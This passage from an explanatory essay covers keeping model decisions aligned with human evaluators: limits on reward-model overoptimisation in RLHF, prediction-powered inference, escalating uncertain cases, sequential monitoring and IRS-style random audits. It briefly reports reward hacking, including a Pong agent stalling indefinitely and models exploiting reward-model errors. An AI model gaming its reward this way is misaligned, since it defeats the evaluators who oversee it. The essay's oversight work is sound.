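from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This takes no extra human work. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like stopping the training early and didn't improve the true score at any given distance, though they caution that other settings might give a different result. The developer still has to know roughly where to stop. A funder could similarly limit how much any project's share may change in one round. This would contain the damage from a bad list, but projects that already got too much would keep most of it.

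Using several reward models takes more computation, because each one has to score every output, and it helps only if they make different mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to approve an answer, accepted 55% of wrong answers after training. Individually, the judges accepted between 57% and 92%. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 47%, so the main problem was that each judge accepted too many wrong answers.

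The strongest evidence supports collecting new comparisons during training. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues found that a program trained only on comparisons from the start of the process sometimes learned to keep the ball in play indefinitely in Pong, neither losing nor scoring points. People who saw those games could have corrected it. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with new comparisons, should add βd × ln k to the true score. If so, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

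*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, using comparisons from a larger reward model on 1,000 prompts in each. In the first round, the true score eventually collapsed and turned negative. By the fourth it stayed positive, provided each round restarted from the original language model. It did so even when the reward model was trained only on data from the latest 1,000 prompts, so the benefit came partly from fresh data and not just more data. Combining the data from all the rounds worked best, although the gains levelled off after three rounds. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did little better than using the latest one.

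Wolf and colleagues also found that a language model was hard to repair once it had over-optimised. Restarting is safer, but it discards what the model learned in earlier rounds. Keeping all the old comparisons takes no extra human time, although training the reward model takes longer with every round.

Collecting comparisons mainly takes people's time, and the amount varies widely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for a training run. Deep Funding's jurors typically spent 2.8 minutes on a pair of core projects, and at that rate 5,000 comparisons would take over 230 hours.

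A funder with so little jury time could use a simpler model. Cao and Bayati skip the reward model and use each comparison to adjust a few coefficients, choosing the next comparison based on earlier answers. In their crowdfunding test, their method always beat fitting a preference model to the same comparisons, though the evaluators were simulated. It would suit a formula with a handful of factors, such as the food charity's, better than it would suit a language model that reads code.

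Organisers can also reserve the jury's time for the end of a contest. If they pick ten finalists using the existing sample and then ask for 100 new comparisons, the jurors need less than five hours in total. The list that matched 95% of the old answers in the example above would match only about 60 of the 100 new ones.

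## Measuring and limiting the gap between model and evaluators

New judgments at the end of a contest can expose a bad list, but an organisation that keeps using a model has to keep checking it. It needs to know how far the model's decisions are from its evaluators' on average, which decisions to hand back to people, and whether the gap is growing. It can learn much of this from a modest stream of random spot-checks. The guarantees from these checks apply only to averages, so they don't show that a particular decision is right.

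### Correcting the average

Suppose a funder receives 10,000 applications, and a model gives them an average score of 6.2 out of 10. Evaluators score a random 200 without seeing the model's scores, and on those 200 their scores average 0.5 points lower than the model's. The funder can estimate that the evaluators' average for all 10,000 would have been 5.7.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea into a general method. For an average, the estimate is

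model's average on all cases + average of (human − model) on the checked cases

and the 95% interval around it is

± 1.96 × √(s²/n + v²/N)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between human and model scores, n is the number of checks, v is the standard deviation of the model's scores, and N is the number of unchecked cases. If s is 2, the first term under the root is 4/200 = 0.02. The second is tiny because N is large, so the funder's estimate is 5.7 ± 0.28.

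The interval is valid no matter how bad the model is, because a bad model only makes it wider. If the evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of 3, their 200 scores alone would give an interval of ± 0.42, and the funder would need about 450 evaluator scores to match the combined method. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages and call it the difference estimator.

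A weak model can make the original method worse than ignoring the model altogether. Gemma's scores for UK grant applications, for example, had a correlation of only 0.26 with the average reviewer score. If they were as spread out as the reviewers', the combined interval would be about 22% wider than one from the reviewers' scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much the model's scores count, down to nothing if they are useless. When there are many unchecked cases and the model has a correlation of r with the evaluators, n checks then become worth about

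n / (1 − r²)

With Gemma, 200 checks would be worth about 214, which hardly justifies the trouble.

Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tried the method with a stronger model on 568 conversations that experts had labelled safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called about 65.5% of them risky, while the experts called 52.5% risky. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and used the model's verdicts for the rest. The corrected intervals contained the experts' figure as often as they should, and were as precise as intervals from 143 to 157 expert labels. The interval around the model's uncorrected average was even narrower, but it was centred too high.

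None of this makes any single score reliable. If the differences in the funder's sample follow a bell curve, then even after the funder subtracts 0.5 from every score, about 3,200 of the 10,000 applicants will have a score at least 2 points away from the one evaluators would have given. The average also stays the same if the model swaps the scores of a strong application and a weak one, but the wrong applicant gets the grant.

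When a fund has a fixed total, comparing the model's average weight with the jury's cannot reveal a gap, because the weights of 98 projects always average 1/98, regardless of the method. The organisers need to average the absolute gaps between the model's and the jury's weights, or count how often the two pick different winners. Both measures include noise in the jurors' judgments, so even a perfect model would not score zero.

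### Passing uncertain cases to people

Since the average can't protect individual applicants, an organisation may prefer selective escalation, in which the model decides only the cases it is likely to get right and people decide the rest. This requires a trustworthy measure of the model's confidence, but *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that language models overestimate how often people will agree with them.

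They instead simulate several people. They show the model a few examples of human choices, ask it to predict the verdict on a new pair, and repeat this with up to five different sets of examples. If the predictions conflict, confidence is low.

The method then uses 500 human comparisons to set how confident the model must be to decide a pair. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating an upper bound on how often the model disagrees with people on the pairs it would decide. It stops before that bound exceeds a set limit. Suppose the limit is 15%, and at one threshold the model would decide 300 of the 500 pairs and disagree with people on 36. The observed rate is 12% and the 90% upper bound is about 14.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 40 disagreements, the bound would exceed the limit. If future cases resemble the 500, there is at least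 a 90% chance that the chosen threshold keeps disagreement within the limit.

Jung and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two chatbots. A cheap model judged each pair first and passed it to a stronger one if its confidence was low. With a target of 85% agreement, the three models together decided 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4, judging every pair alone, agreed with people about 78% of the time and never met the target. When the researchers set GPT-4's threshold by the observed error rate instead of the upper bound, it decided about as many pairs (60.9%) but met the target in only 54% of runs.

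The other 36.8% of pairs still need a human verdict. At that rate, jurors would have to decide about 1,360 of GG24's roughly 3,700 dependency weights, and they had managed only about 200 comparisons between projects. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in this test and could probably decide more. But the pairs the models abstained on are also harder for people. An average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the pairs the models decided, so one juror's verdict may not be enough to settle an escalated case. For factual questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the model search the web before it abstains, which should leave fewer cases for people.

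The weak point is the assumption that future cases resemble the 500. Jung and colleagues tested it by setting the thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, which suggests it can handle ordinary change. But nobody in the experiment was trying to fool the judge. A grant applicant who discovers what makes a model confident will use it, much as a model in training learns to exploit errors in its reward model. Organisations should therefore have people review a random sample of the confident decisions, in addition to the doubtful ones.

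### Testing every week without false alarms

Continuing random checks can show when a model has stopped matching its evaluators. But testing each week's batch separately produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of one, a model that hasn't changed has a 93% chance of setting off at least one in a year.

A running score avoids this. Suppose a disagreement rate of 5% is acceptable and 10% is not. The score starts at 1, and after each check the organisation multiplies it by

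0.10 / 0.05 = 2 if the evaluator disagrees with the model

0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947 if she agrees

While the true rate is 5%, the score does not grow on average, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. By Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives as a basis for continuous monitoring, such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The organisation can therefore look at the score after every check, for as long as it likes, and raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

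If the rate rises to 10% just as monitoring begins, the score takes about 160 checks on average to reach 20, and about one time in ten it takes more than 320. A single test with its size fixed in advance would need about 150 checks for an 80% chance of detecting the same rise, so being able to look at the results at any time adds few checks on average.

The delay can still let many errors through. At 10 checks a week, 160 checks take 16 weeks. In that time, a model that makes 1,000 decisions a week would make about 800 more errors than at the old error rate. At 40 checks a week, the figure is about 200.

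Smaller rises are much harder to catch. With these multipliers, a rate of 7% makes the score shrink slowly, so the alarm may never sound. An organisation that cares about 7% has to choose multipliers suited to that rate, and it will need many more checks.

A long run of good results also delays the alarm. After 500 checks at a 5% rate, the score will typically have fallen to about 0.0002, and a rise to 10% would then take about 560 more checks to detect instead of 160. Merad and colleagues warn that monitors tracking the average error since the start also react slowly, and suggest using only recent batches. The organisation can reset the running score to 1 every year. The risk of a false alarm is then at most 5% each year, or at most one false alarm every 20 years on average.

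AI labels can shorten the delay, though perhaps not by much. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitored a small language model using one correct label and 15 AI-generated labels at each step. They made its questions harder from step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with 530 using the correct labels alone. With a stronger labelling model, it came at about 450. The tests were lenient, generally allowing up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

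*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should respond to the model's errors, not to every change in the cases. For example, a funder that starts receiving more biology proposals doesn't need to retrain its model unless the model scores them inaccurately.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the model or the evaluators changed. Deep Funding's jurors, for example, may come to value different things. Organisers could check by mixing a few old cases into each batch. If evaluators contradict their own earlier verdicts more often than they used to, their standards have probably changed, and the model needs new judgments to learn from.

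### Why tax authorities audit some people at random

All of these methods need checks on cases that nobody had a reason to suspect, and such checks look wasteful. Tax authorities have long argued about this. An auditor who examines only suspicious returns collects more money per audit but learns nothing about the rest. If freelancers find a new way to hide income and the model rates them as low risk, nobody audits them, so the audits produce no evidence that the model is wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

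The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) aims most of its audits at returns that look likely to understate the tax owed. A separate research programme has audited about 15,000 returns a year, chosen at random within groups defined by income and tax credits. The IRS uses those results to train its main risk model and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the IRS projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021.

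Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate average underpayment. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as a miniature tax system. Each year a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit and learned the results a year later. They added up the extra tax it found and compared its estimate of average underpayment with the true figure.

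| How the program chose returns | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Random variation in the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Mostly highest, about 10% at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Weighted random sampling | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

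The last method groups returns by predicted underpayment, selects from the high-risk groups more often, and chooses at random within each group. It then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a return that had a 1% chance of an audit counts as 100 returns. This removes the bias in principle, and the method found only 7% less revenue than the most aggressive strategy.

Henderson and colleagues prefer the weighted method because public agencies often have to produce unbiased estimates. But in any one year its estimate would typically be off by about 25%, compared with about 10% for the strategy with about 10% random audits. An organisation that wants a rough warning soon might reasonably accept some bias to get a smaller error. One that will combine many years of estimates should avoid bias because, unlike random error, it doesn't average out over time.

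The most aggressive strategy did surprisingly well at raising revenue, partly because its poor predictions led it to audit many ordinary returns. A more accurate model would audit fewer ordinary returns by accident, so random audits would matter more. Random audits do burden honest people, and more than half of these audits found less than $200.

The IRS has since begun to use AI even to select returns for its research audits. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that GAO found in June 2024 that the agency had not finished documenting key components of the selection models. This documentation matters because nobody can reweight a sample properly without knowing how likely each return was to be selected. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), later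 recommended a plan for monitoring the agency's selection models. Its title also suggests using audit results as extra training data. But results from targeted audits would need the same reweighting, or the model would learn mainly from taxpayers it had already flagged.

A funder has the same problem with the applications its model rejects, and can address it by sending a few of them, chosen at random, to its evaluators.

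### Choosing what to check

**Organisers should have the model's complete, final list of answers before they draw the sample.** Otherwise builders can concentrate on the cases that evaluators will check, or copy the evaluators' answers as some GG24 contestants did. Organisers can publish a digital fingerprint of the list to prove that nobody changed it, then draw the cases with random numbers generated after the deadline.

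The formula for correcting an average also assumes that the model never learned from the checked cases, but an organisation with few judgments may not want to set any aside. It can instead use the method from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which divides the judgments into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used as the test. Zrnic and Candès found that this gives more precise results than reserving one part for training.

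**Large awards need more frequent checks.** If a programme pays $50,000 to each of 10 projects and $500 to each of 1,000 others, half of the money goes to the ten. A simple random sample of 100 projects would include only one of the ten on average, and 35% of the time it would include none. Checking all ten and a random 90 of the rest makes more sense.

The organisers then have to reweight. Suppose the model's awards differ from the evaluators' by $5,000 in total for the ten large projects and by an average of $50 for the 90 small ones. Each small project in the sample stands for about 11, so the estimated total is

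$5,000 + 1,000 × $50 = $55,000

If the organisers took the plain average over the 100 checks and multiplied it by 1,010 projects, they would get about $96,000.

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that financial auditors commonly sample accounts in proportion to their reported value, because that value limits how large an error can be. This works for overpayments, since a $500 grant can be at most $500 too high, but not for underpayments. The model may give nothing to a project that deserves $10,000, and sampling by value would never select that project.

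Every project therefore needs some minimum chance of a check, preferably not a tiny chance. If the neglected project had a 1% chance, checking it would add $1 million to the estimated error, as much as the whole programme. At 10%, it would add $100,000.

AI predictions can help decide which cases people should check. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) use them to guide which transactions an auditor samples. Their interval for the misstated share of the money remains valid after every check, so the auditor can stop once it is narrow enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) also uses predictions to choose which records to verify, and its method usually needed substantially fewer checks than rival methods that also allow early stopping. The gain depends on how good the predictions are. In Merad and colleagues'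 safety test, picking conversations that the AI was unsure about worked no better than dividing the checks sensibly among five subject areas.

Organisers should report errors by group, because an overall disagreement rate can hide a group that the model judges badly. This requires enough checks in each group. Merad and colleagues advise at least 50 labels per group for their standard intervals, but even 50 give only a rough estimate. If evaluators disagree with 5 of 50 decisions in a group, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. With ten groups, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fail a 5% test by luck, so organisers should recheck a group that looks bad before they act on the result.

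Organisers need to choose the groups before they see the results, and the people affected may know best which ones matter. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), for example, concluded that the IRS could better address equity when choosing which returns claiming refundable tax credits to audit.

These reports should show results for contested cases separately. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that AI judges often appear to match or beat people when researchers pool several people's labels into one answer, because pooling hides the cases on which people disagreed. Two evaluators should judge part of the sample separately, so that the organisers can see how well the model does on cases where the evaluators agree and on cases where they don't.

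### Errors that no sample can find

Every method here compares the model with the evaluators, so none of them can find a mistake that the model and evaluators share. If the funder's evaluators and its model both score well-written applications a point too high, the difference between their scores is zero, and 10,000 checks will only make the funder more certain of that. Evaluators who see the model's answer first will share even more of its mistakes.

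The IRS has a version of this problem because examiners miss some unpaid tax even in research audits. GAO explains that the IRS adjusts its estimates for what they miss. To calculate that adjustment, the IRS needs evidence other than more audits of the same kind, such as a comparison between examiners who find a lot of unpaid tax and those who find little.

It can be impossible to tell from the evaluators' scores whether a preference is a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for AI judges that favour long answers. The correction helped only where the human standard didn't share that preference. On a set of machine-written summaries, the human scores had a correlation of 0.79 with length, and removing the effect of length made the judge worse at finding the summaries people rated highest (0.43, down from 0.52). The longer summaries may have been better, or the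 people who scored them may have had the same bias as the AI. More scores from the same people wouldn't settle this, but testing readers on what they had learned from each summary might.

Sampling also can't show that the organisers asked the wrong question. If a funder wants to pay for future work but asks jurors about past contributions, a model can match every answer and still allocate the money to finished projects. Merad and colleagues make the same point about their own software, which gives valid intervals for whatever its users decide to measure, even if it isn't worth measuring.

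Some problems are visible only in the complete allocation. Deep Funding's jurors thought 30% was an unreasonable share for one repository, but that share came from their own comparisons, and more comparisons of the same kind might only have confirmed it. Before paying anyone, organisers should show evaluators the whole allocation and ask whether they would approve it and what is missing.
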